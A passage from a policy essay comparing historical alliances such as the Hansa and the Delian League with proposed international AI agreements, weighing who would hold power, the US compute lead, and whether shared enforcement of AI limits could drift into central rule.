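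The Hansa punished disobedience mainly by excluding towns from its privileges. It excluded Cologne in 1471 for siding with England during a naval war, and the city returned a few years later. The threat worked only while the privileges were worth having. Dutch ships took over much of the Baltic trade, Ivan III of Moscow closed the Hansa's trading post at Novgorod in 1494, and Elizabeth I ended its privileges in London in 1598. Meanwhile, princes were bringing many towns under closer control. A town that got little from the Hansa and had to obey its prince had less and less reason to pay for embassies or attend meetings.

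Only nine towns were represented at the last Diet, in 1669. Nobody formally dissolved the league, and Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen went on using its name. Lübeck remained a self-governing city, apart from a few years under Napoleon, until the Nazi government merged it into a Prussian province in 1937.

The Hansa lasted for centuries without turning into an empire, partly because it had so little central power. That weakness also made it a poor defence against kings and princes. However, its members usually needed much less from one another than Greek cities did when facing a Persian invasion.

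### Why the best-known cases mislead

Leagues that became empires tend to leave more evidence. Athens carved records of its allies' tribute on stone, and Thucydides wrote about those allies because the Athenian empire led to a great war. By contrast, almost all the surviving writing about the Calaurian League, a religious association of seven Greek cities, is a short passage by the geographer Strabo. Hundreds of local alliances may have ended without anyone describing them. If so, a list of famous leagues exaggerates how often leagues became empires, although it may also omit small leagues whose strongest town absorbed the rest.

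Historians also decide what to call an alliance after they know how it ended. "Delian League" and "Peloponnesian League" are modern names, and the Greeks usually spoke of the Athenians or the Spartans "and their allies". The siege of Naxos looks like a first step towards empire because Athens later besieged Thasos and Samos. If Persia had destroyed the Athenian fleet a year after Naxos, historians might have remembered the siege as strict wartime discipline. Even members could find it convenient to be vague about what their league was. In 1469, the English government held all Hanseatic merchants responsible for the seizure of some English ships, and the Hansa replied that it was only a confederation of towns, not a corporation.

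The cases also influenced one another. Athens wrote the charter of its second league to reassure cities that remembered the first. Sparta treated its allies more harshly after it defeated Athens, and Philip of Macedon used the familiar language of Greek freedom when he organised the League of Corinth. Scholars who compare societies call this kind of influence between cases Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. Five Greek leagues that influenced one another provide less evidence than five unconnected ones would.

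### How much one doubtful case can matter

Nine well-known leagues are not enough to establish how often leagues become empires, and even the count among these nine depends heavily on how the doubtful cases are classified. Athens's first league and Rome's alliance with the Latins and Italians clearly became empires under their leaders. Athens's second league, the covenant of Jin and Chu, the Achaean League and the Hansa did not. The other three are doubtful. Tenochtitlan may have controlled the Triple Alliance from the start, the German states joined a federation that Prussia dominated, and Sparta became imperial only in the last decades of its league.

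| Leagues counted as ending in empire | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Athens's first league and Rome's | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| The same, plus the Triple Alliance | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| The same, plus the German states | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| The same, plus Sparta's league | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| The same, with the League of Corinth and the Warsaw Pact added to the sample | 7 of 11 | 64% |

Each doubtful league changes the share by 11 percentage points. A reader could defend any line of the table, though the last is the hardest to justify because the two extra leagues were under one power from the start. If Gillespie is right that there was no Triple Alliance, removing it leaves two out of eight, or 25 per cent. Adding NATO as a league that has not become an empire would lower the first line to 20 per cent, but NATO still exists, so its outcome is not settled.

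Even if every league were classified correctly, nine cases would be too few to give a precise rate. If the nine were a random sample of unconnected leagues, two empires among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be enough to reject the idea that leagues almost always become empires, but the sample plainly isn't random.

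The way Athens gained control looks less typical than the result. Among these nine leagues, only the allies of Athens are known to have lost their forces mainly by paying the leader to replace them.

Outsiders ended more of these leagues than their own leaders did. Thebes broke Sparta's power, Philip ended Athens's second league, Wu upset the peace between Jin and Chu, and Rome defeated the Achaeans. The members of all four had good reason to worry about being too weak together as well as having too strong a leader.

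## Who would hold power in the proposed AI agreements

People who design AI agreements have to guard against the members being too weak as a group as well as against one leader becoming too powerful. Their proposals differ widely on who should vote, inspect and punish. Two of them include draft treaties, so readers can check what each member could do.

### A treaty with two leaders

Scher and colleagues, whose treaty has the strictest cap on training, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They fear that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's methods. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, perhaps for decades, while researchers looked for a safe way to proceed. They think the treaty has to restrain everyone, because if only the United States and China halted, the next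 developers would probably catch up within a couple of years.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would govern the agreement. It could act only by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body under the council would organise inspections and propose changes to the caps. In an emergency its director-general could change a cap at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the leaders of both countries accepted it. The council could invite other states to join its debates but not to vote, and it could admit new members.

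Any training run above 10²² operations, wherever it took place, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either government could block a French laboratory's project by refusing. The United States and China would also interview researchers in other countries and could place auditors in organisations whose work came close to forbidden research.

The treaty covers research because a fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of sixteen chips outside inspected sites would have to fall to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would soon be checking home computers. Restricting research is probably less intrusive, but it would give the council a say over what scientists may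 study.

The two leaders, the United States and China, would be freer than the other members. Each would have inspectors in the other's declared data centres and would keep spying on the other. But a search of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so either leader could veto a search on its own soil. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these searches, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The consensus rule would presumably also let either leader block a finding that it had broken the agreement. A veto would look suspicious, and the other leader could respond with its own power, but a smaller member would have no veto and would lack the power to respond in this way.

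If a state seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on AI hardware. On paper, every member would have the same right to act, so Belgium could bomb an American data centre. Outside emergencies, the member would first have to try sanctions or other pressure. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but the United States could veto the verdict on its own actions.

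A member could leave on twelve months' notice, during which it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or send them somewhere the council approved. Athens took Thasos's fleet after a siege, whereas this treaty would require a departing state to disarm before it left. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the clause, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. But the clause would work only against states that the leaders could coerce. If the United States left, probably only China could even try to make it give up its chips.

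The two leaders could also amend the treaty by themselves. Other members could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their suggestions.

This looks much like the covenant of 546 BC, under which the smaller Chinese states had to pay court to both Jin and Chu. Two powers would rule jointly for as long as each needed the other. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and gives up the American lead. But they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

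### The comparison with wartime coalitions

Sceptics often ask why the United States and China would cooperate so closely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), a companion essay to the treaty, answers with a list of rivals who joined forces against an urgent threat. The list begins with the Hellenic League and includes the Holy League against the Ottomans, the Allies of the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Such a coalition tries to defeat a threat, whereas an alliance such as NATO tries to deter one. MIRI adds that coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

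The Hellenic League is a fair example of how such alliances begin, since some of its members had to stop fighting one another to join. Its later history fits less well. MIRI dates the league's end to 479 BC, but the Delian League grew out of it and kept collecting tribute after the war with Persia ended. A coalition may therefore outlast the threat it was formed to meet if its leader finds it useful.

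The Greeks could see whether a Persian fleet was coming, but superintelligence would remain a danger for as long as somebody might build it. The treaty has no end date. MIRI describes the halt as temporary, but both leaders would have to agree to lift it, so either could keep it going long after most other members thought the danger had passed.

MIRI concedes that critics could say the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat. The objection that it is not external seems the most serious. Persia was a foreign enemy, but superintelligence would most likely come from a company in one of the two leading states, so the coalition's leaders would also be the members most suspected of breaking the limits.

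MIRI also points out that wartime allies often start planning for peace before they have won the war. Its example is Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war financial system. The United States, by then the strongest of the allies attending, received the largest share of votes in both institutions the conference created.

### A joint project with an American majority

Governments could also build advanced AI together instead of stopping it. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, sets out a plan for this in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation of the 1960s. Forethought says the plan's details are almost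 certainly wrong, and offers them to give critics something specific to work on.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would invest in the project and stop training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty would allow training runs above 10²⁷ operations only if the project approves them and can check that the resulting model could do little to automate AI research.

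An ally with its own AI programme would pay into a common one instead, much as Athens's allies came to pay money instead of supplying ships. It would give up less than those allies did, because half of the project's data centres would be in founding states other than the United States, and the Dutch would still make the lithography machines.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. The last 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy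 a model or how to enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes.

The American share depends on which shares count towards the total.

| Shares that count | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of them | 52% |
| All except the 23 per cent on sale, if companies buy it all or nobody has yet bought any | 68% |
| Only those of the nine founders | 78% |

Forethought evidently means the first line. Under either of the others, the United States would have the two-thirds it needs for major decisions without any ally's support. The treaty would have to specify that unsold shares and company shares count in the total.

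In Forethought's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four of America's eight partners could block it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. Without it, the eight could not block a major decision by themselves, even together, because they would have only 15 per cent of the votes. The list of major decisions does not include adjusting the 10²⁷ threshold, so the United States could apparently change it alone.

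Forethought's proposal adds technical controls to voting. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founding states, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of those states agreed. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These controls are meant to stop the United States from seizing everything once the project has built AGI.

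These safeguards are better than anything the allies of Athens had, because they could work without a fleet. They would be weakest while the project was using its models. Divided weights are safe in storage, but a data centre has to put them together to run the model, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. American soldiers could also disconnect a kill switch from the machines it controls, if they acted before anyone used it.

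The treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements by 2045, or within five years of building AGI if that came sooner. This would stop a hurried first draft from lasting forever, but the most important negotiation might come at a bad time for the allies. Fearon's argument about rising powers applies here, because five years after AGI, the United States might need Dutch machines and foreign investment much less than it does now. The draft sets out no procedure for leaving before the deadline.

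Forethought wants the other democracies to form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington as a group. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. This would be a good precaution by Nexon and Wright's test, since a league starts to become imperial when each member deals with the leader separately. The coalition would also have to form early, while its threats could still influence Washington.

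### Off-switches for many states

Forethought would give kill switches to nine governments. A bolder design would spread the power to stop AI development among all the members of a much larger international body, which would run most of the world's frontier compute at a few remote sites. Any 30 per cent of the members could switch the sites off. In a body of 100 states, thirty could halt a project that the other seventy supported, but no single state could halt a project or prevent others from halting one. If the switches failed or somebody took over the body, states with long-range missiles could destroy the sites as a last resort, without killing many people because the sites would be remote.

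This would give small members a power that leagues have rarely offered them, because the thirty would not need forces of their own. But a strong state with twenty-nine dependable clients would also control the switch, and could threaten to use it whenever the others displeased it. The missiles would bring back the old inequality, since few states have them. The switches would cover only the chips that governments had handed over. The strongest state would have the most chips to give up, and so the least reason to join.

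### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) starts from the contest between democracies and autocracies. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and coordinate their rules on dangerous models. The coalition would grow by making membership more attractive and staying outside less so until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

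Amodei writes that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which rules out empire as Doyle defines it. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, which are domestic matters. Willing democracies could accept these conditions easily enough, and they are much better than those most leading states have imposed. Somebody would still have to judge whether a country met them, and the essay does not name a council or court to do it. If nobody else had the job, it would probably fall to the country that controlled the most chips.

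Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the day after Amodei's essay came out, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order is an example of what dependence might mean, since allies that relied on those models had no vote on it. A coalition might have required Washington to consult them first, but the essay doesn't propose such a requirement.

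That same week, Jordan Ryan, a writer on the United Nations and global governance, made a different criticism in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but argued that a closed group of states could not verify what happened in countries outside it, where some of the worst risks might arise. The group would also lack legitimacy, since the countries expected to obey its rules would have had no part in writing them. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government was a member.

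Ryan pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, both meant for rivals as well as allies. He proposed a process in the UN General Assembly and a body with wider membership that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan's point about verification is strong, because the state most worth inspecting is usually a rival. A rival inside the agreement would also give smaller members somebody else to turn to, which Amodei's coalition would not. But the nuclear precedent is less equal than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members. The same five have vetoes in the UN Security Council. A broader body would need a way to enforce its decisions against the United States or China, and Ryan does not explain what that would be.

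### What governments have agreed so far

The arrangements governments have made are much looser than any of these designs, and some are not about restraint. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a group of friendly states that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things the AI industry needs. It could give its members leverage over outsiders, but it does not limit how large a model any of them may train. China's July 2025 proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization emphasized shared rules and wider access for developing countries, and it did not include a cap on training either.

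Smaller countries may have reasons to want to belong to both the American and Chinese groups. A letter drafted in August 2026 would have told governments to choose between them, though it isn't clear whether anyone sent it. The demand would have mattered even without a training cap, because an ally that has ruled out joining the other group has less to bargain with.

The only direct arrangement between the United States and China is the dialogue they announced in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text gives anyone the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training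 run.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to use the next session to share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted them first to agree on what counts as a major risk. Its piece, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to. Setting consequences for failing to report would be a small step from conversation towards enforcement. But two days before the presidents' November summit, little of this was public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said who would staff the channel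 or what would follow an alert.

Whether the dialogue has met depends on which talks count. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September, before the announcement. The presidents also discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover almost anything, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the separate session promised for November as due that month, and it remains unclear whether it took place.

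### The designs compared

| Question | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Forethought's joint project | Amodei's coalition | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the means of force? | States keep their chips at inspected sites; any member may attack a violator's | Half the project's compute is in the United States and half in other founding states | Members keep their own forces and share chips | Each country, with no new limits |
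| Who sets the limits and judges disputes? | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States on most matters; two-thirds of votes on major ones | Not specified | Nobody |
| Do the rules bind the leader? | Partly; each leader can veto searches of its secret sites | On major decisions, if other founders must consent | Common standards, but no stated way to enforce them | There are no binding rules |
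| Can a member leave? | Yes, if it gives up its large chip clusters | No procedure before the permanent treaty | Apparently, but it could lose access to chips | Yes |
| Is there a rival power to turn to? | The other leader, when the two disagree | China, unless it joins | China | Each is the other's main rival |

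## The case that shared enforcement only delays central rule

None of these designs would make the members equal, and the United States would enter any of them with a large lead in AI over nearly everyone else. Pessimists about shared enforcement expect the limits to preserve or even widen this lead until the agreement lapses or the United States no longer needs it.

### How unequal the members would be

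The biggest inequality is in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. An older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The methods differ, so the two figures for China don't show that its share has fallen.

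Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its whole domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

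The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller, and harder to measure. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in spring 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI judged that the gap had closed "almost completely".

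Who leads in AI also depends on the skill being tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In a British and American test of hacking ability, whose results came out a week later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The hacking test matters more for a league that may have to sabotage a violator's computers.

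The American lead seems to have grown again since then. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis now scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, in twelfth place. Part of the change comes from the test, which the firm made harder in late October; the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months. Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months, which is a short lead for a country with about seven times its rival's compute.

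### A lead that compounds

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a lead of a few months in building AGI could be enough to rule others. The first project to build AGI has to decide who will have final authority over it, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The board would then control those systems and the more advanced ones they helped design. If AGI sped up AI research enough, in what is often called an intelligence explosion, the project might have superintelligence before anyone else had AGI. It could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It might decide to share its power, but nobody could force it to. The project would in effect be a world government, even if its founders had not intended that.

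This depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how far it goes before it slows down, and how much of it can happen inside the project without outsiders' help. Forethought says nobody knows, but the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. It describes the note as work in progress and says it holds the policy conclusions weakly.

A lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the leader is seven months ahead and ability, on some suitable scale, grows threefold a year, the leader has 1.9 times its rival's ability. With tenfold annual growth it has 3.8 times as much, and with hundredfold growth about 15 times. A rival that stays seven months behind could therefore still become helpless as progress speeds up.

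Forethought thinks other countries might restore the balance by threatening war, or by refusing to supply parts for making chips, unless the project shared its model. But it thinks such threats would be less likely to work against a group of governments, because the group would have more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. For the same reasons, a league strong enough to enforce AI limits on everybody might be too strong for outsiders to restrain.

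Forethought still prefers a group to a single government, since the other members could resist if one became more authoritarian. It wants democracies to run the project, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good form of government, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. It also wants each member to have a fixed share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares may become badly out of proportion in time. They would also preserve whatever advantage the leading member had at signing.

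Countries outside the project might steal its model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought therefore proposes promising them large benefits and giving them credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty later. But the project would be the kind of fast-growing power that, in Fearon's account, cannot bind itself, so it isn't clear what could make the assurances credible.

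AI limits would delay this first project but might not change who was best placed to build it. If a treaty froze everything for ten years and then collapsed, the country with 72 per cent of the compute would still be in the lead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would turn into domination. A decisive military advantage would require a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own projects. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since few governments would try to conquer a country that could still destroy one of their cities. And if other states saw the advantage coming, they could use threats or force to stop the leader's project before it was ready.

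The last of these is grim reassurance, because the attack that prevented central rule might start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman treat that danger as a reason not to race at all, and argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it. A rival that slipped slightly further behind each year might also neither keep pace nor attack. In Powell's account of bargaining, a state that loses ground in small steps may never reach a moment when fighting is worthwhile.

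The record since 2023 is more encouraging. Compute alone does not seem to decide the race, since the Chinese companies are still in it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. One way followers make up for this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Leaders have trouble preventing distillation while they sell access to their models.

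The American government and leading AI companies are now trying harder to stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to counter the practice. Qi suspects that AI's growing part in improving AI is another reason for the renewed American lead. If so, copying could become harder for followers, since a model's answers to customers reveal little about how its successor was made. The past three years are good evidence that leads erode while followers can learn from the leader's products, but weaker evidence about a race in which the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

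### When the enforcer is exempt

Whoever enforces AI limits may want better AI than those it polices. Inspectors who have never worked with a dangerous model may not recognise the signs of one. A state that secretly broke the limits might use its new system to hide the work or attack the inspectors' computers. A leader could therefore sincerely argue that its own research had to continue. Forethought's joint project would have such an exemption, since its members would stop training frontier models on their own while the project carried on.

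Exempting the leader from a limit on AI research can concentrate power faster than an open race. Suppose the leader starts with 1.5 times its rival's ability. In a race, the leader's ability triples each year and the rival's grows 2.5-fold, so after one year the leader has 1.8 times its rival's ability. Under the limit, the leader's ability grows by only 50% a year through its exempt research, but the rival's doesn't grow at all, so after one year the leader has 2.25 times its rival's ability.

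| Years | Leader's advantage in an open race | With a limit that exempts the leader | With a limit that binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

In the race, the leader improves 3-fold a year and the rival 2.5-fold, so the leader's advantage grows by only a fifth each year (3 divided by 2.5 is 1.2). If shared limits hold the rival still, an exemption that lets the leader improve by more than 20 per cent a year widens the gap faster than racing would. These numbers are illustrative, though the rates for the race resemble those for hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Stanford HAI puts growth in the world's total AI compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Neither figure measures the ability of any one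 country's models.

Defenders of an exemption can argue that it leaves the leader with less capable AI than a race would. If the rival starts at 1, three years of racing take it to about 16 and the leader to about 41. Under the limit, the rival stays at 1 and the exempt leader reaches only 5. If ruling the world takes superintelligence, a leader at 5 may be less dangerous than one at 41, even though its rival is relatively weaker. But ordinary wars depend on relative strength, and a fivefold advantage in planning attacks or breaking into computers could be decisive long before superintelligence.

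The members could also avoid the problem by granting no general exemption. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has none for its two leaders, though their veto over searches for secret sites could let either exempt itself without asking. The members could instead share the exempt research after a delay. In the example, a rival that received each of the leader's systems a year late would stay at two-thirds of the leader's ability, where it began. But this would give powerful systems to the state that the limit was supposed to restrain, and a leader that feared its rival enough to want an exemption would probably refuse.

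A narrower exemption seems more practical. Enforcers could be allowed extra compute to find hidden data centres and test suspect models, but not to train stronger ones. Other members could station observers in the enforcers' laboratories, though countries that have stopped doing such work themselves would have trouble finding observers who understood it.

### Relying on the leader

The allies of Athens saved trouble and money by letting Athens man their ships. Small states under AI limits could save in the same way by leaving inspection to the leader and buying its chips and models. Inspection takes spies and satellites, but also engineers who know what a large training run looks like. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European, so most governments can hire few people who have built such systems.

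A government without its own experts would have to take the leader's word about who had broken the rules. It couldn't check an accusation against its neighbour or confidently accuse the leader. Even if every member had a vote on the council, most would be voting on evidence that one or two of them had collected.

Chips could make countries dependent even faster. A trireme might last twenty years, but a country's share of the world's compute starts to shrink as soon as it stops buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country that received no more chips would keep only 38 per cent of its original share after one year and 15 per cent after two. A leader could punish it just by delaying a shipment. AI limits that slowed chip production everywhere would weaken this threat, because the chips a country already had would go out of date more slowly.

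Segal, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that middle powers such as Japan, India and the Gulf states hope to reduce their dependence on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in at least one thing the industry needs, such as chips, energy or skilled people. Segal is unsure this is realistic. If the best models keep needing huge amounts of money and power, and can also help improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up. Segal also warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

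For now, these states have an alternative that the allies of Athens lacked. Some developers publish their model weights, and once a government has downloaded a copy, nobody can take it back. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A country that lost access to American models could therefore run something nearly as good, if it had enough chips of its own.

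Strict AI limits might remove this alternative. Developers cannot recall published weights, so an agreement that treated the strongest models as dangerous would probably have to ban publishing those models' weights. Small states would keep their old copies but would need the leader's permission for anything better. Those that make something the chip industry cannot do without have some bargaining power, but most countries make no such thing.

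Small states could also train a joint team of inspectors, which would cost far less than building a frontier model. They would have to start early and keep paying when nothing seemed wrong, and each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

### Agreements that merge

Shared enforcement might also lead to central rule by working well. Countries stay armed partly because, if they disarmed, they couldn't rely on the others' promises. Within a country, the state solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. The American states even created a federal government with power over themselves. Rival great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted, but some people think AI systems that reliably follow fixed rules could provide one.

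If that happened, governments might go beyond a cap on training. Having seen the enforcer handle the cap fairly, they could ask it to check military AI and then to supervise missiles, and each agreement would make the next one easier to negotiate. Because armies are expensive and a balance of power always leaves some risk of war, governments might eventually prefer to hand over their remaining weapons for good. The world would then have a single permanent holder of hard power, the ability to compel others by force, without any conquest.

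Such an enforcer would lack the weaknesses that ended earlier empires. It would face no outside rival like Sparta or Wu, and it would not die or leave quarrelling heirs. Its rules would probably reflect each party's strength when they made the bargain, so the leader would have good reason to sign while its lead was large. If the AI systems negotiating the deal were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, a few people could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent.

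The enforcer would be a central ruler if the members could not remove it, even if it controlled only weapons and left laws, culture and trade alone. Such rule would not have to be tyrannical, and a small country could be safer under it than in a world of competing armies. But a mistake in the enforcer's rules might never be corrected.

The process could stop at several points. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal everything it will do, and somebody could sabotage a system that rivals had trained together. The tools for checking that system would also need checking. Governments accept some risk in every treaty, so they may not need perfect certainty, but they would surely want more certainty before giving up their last weapons than before agreeing to a cap on training. A government that doubted the enforcer would see the final transfer as a huge and sudden loss of power, which in Powell's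 account is what makes fighting worthwhile.

Past leagues show no regular tendency for small bargains to grow into large ones. The Hansa stayed loose for centuries, and members of the German customs union still fought one another. The Achaean League is the best example of a small bargain that did grow into a large one. None of these leagues had an enforcer that could be trusted to stay the same, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in a league that did.

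Members could guard against a permanent merger by giving the enforcer its powers for a fixed period. At the end of that period, it would have to return whatever it held unless all the members renewed its powers. But renewal also gives the strongest member a chance to demand more, as Prussia did in the German customs union.

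## The case that shared enforcement can last

Athens could demand more from its allies because its navy kept growing while theirs disappeared. An AI limit that really bound the leader would keep its advantage from growing, so it would gain no new strength to demand a better bargain. In Powell's terms, power would no longer shift, so a promise made today should still be worth keeping in ten years.

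The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held Britain and the United States to equal fleets of large warships and Japan to three-fifths as much, although the Americans could have outbuilt both. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a member could leave on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan, which resented its ratio, gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936. Limits that preserve the leader's advantage also keep the other members behind, and in this case one of those weaker members ended the arrangement.

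A cap on training would also leave other kinds of growth unrestricted. The leader could keep running its existing models on more and more chips, and only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An agreement would have to cover chips and research as well as training to freeze the leader's advantage.

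### Checking the leader

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if both were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. They would need permission to enter but almost no new technology. Chips that report their own location are at least two years away, because a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's position.

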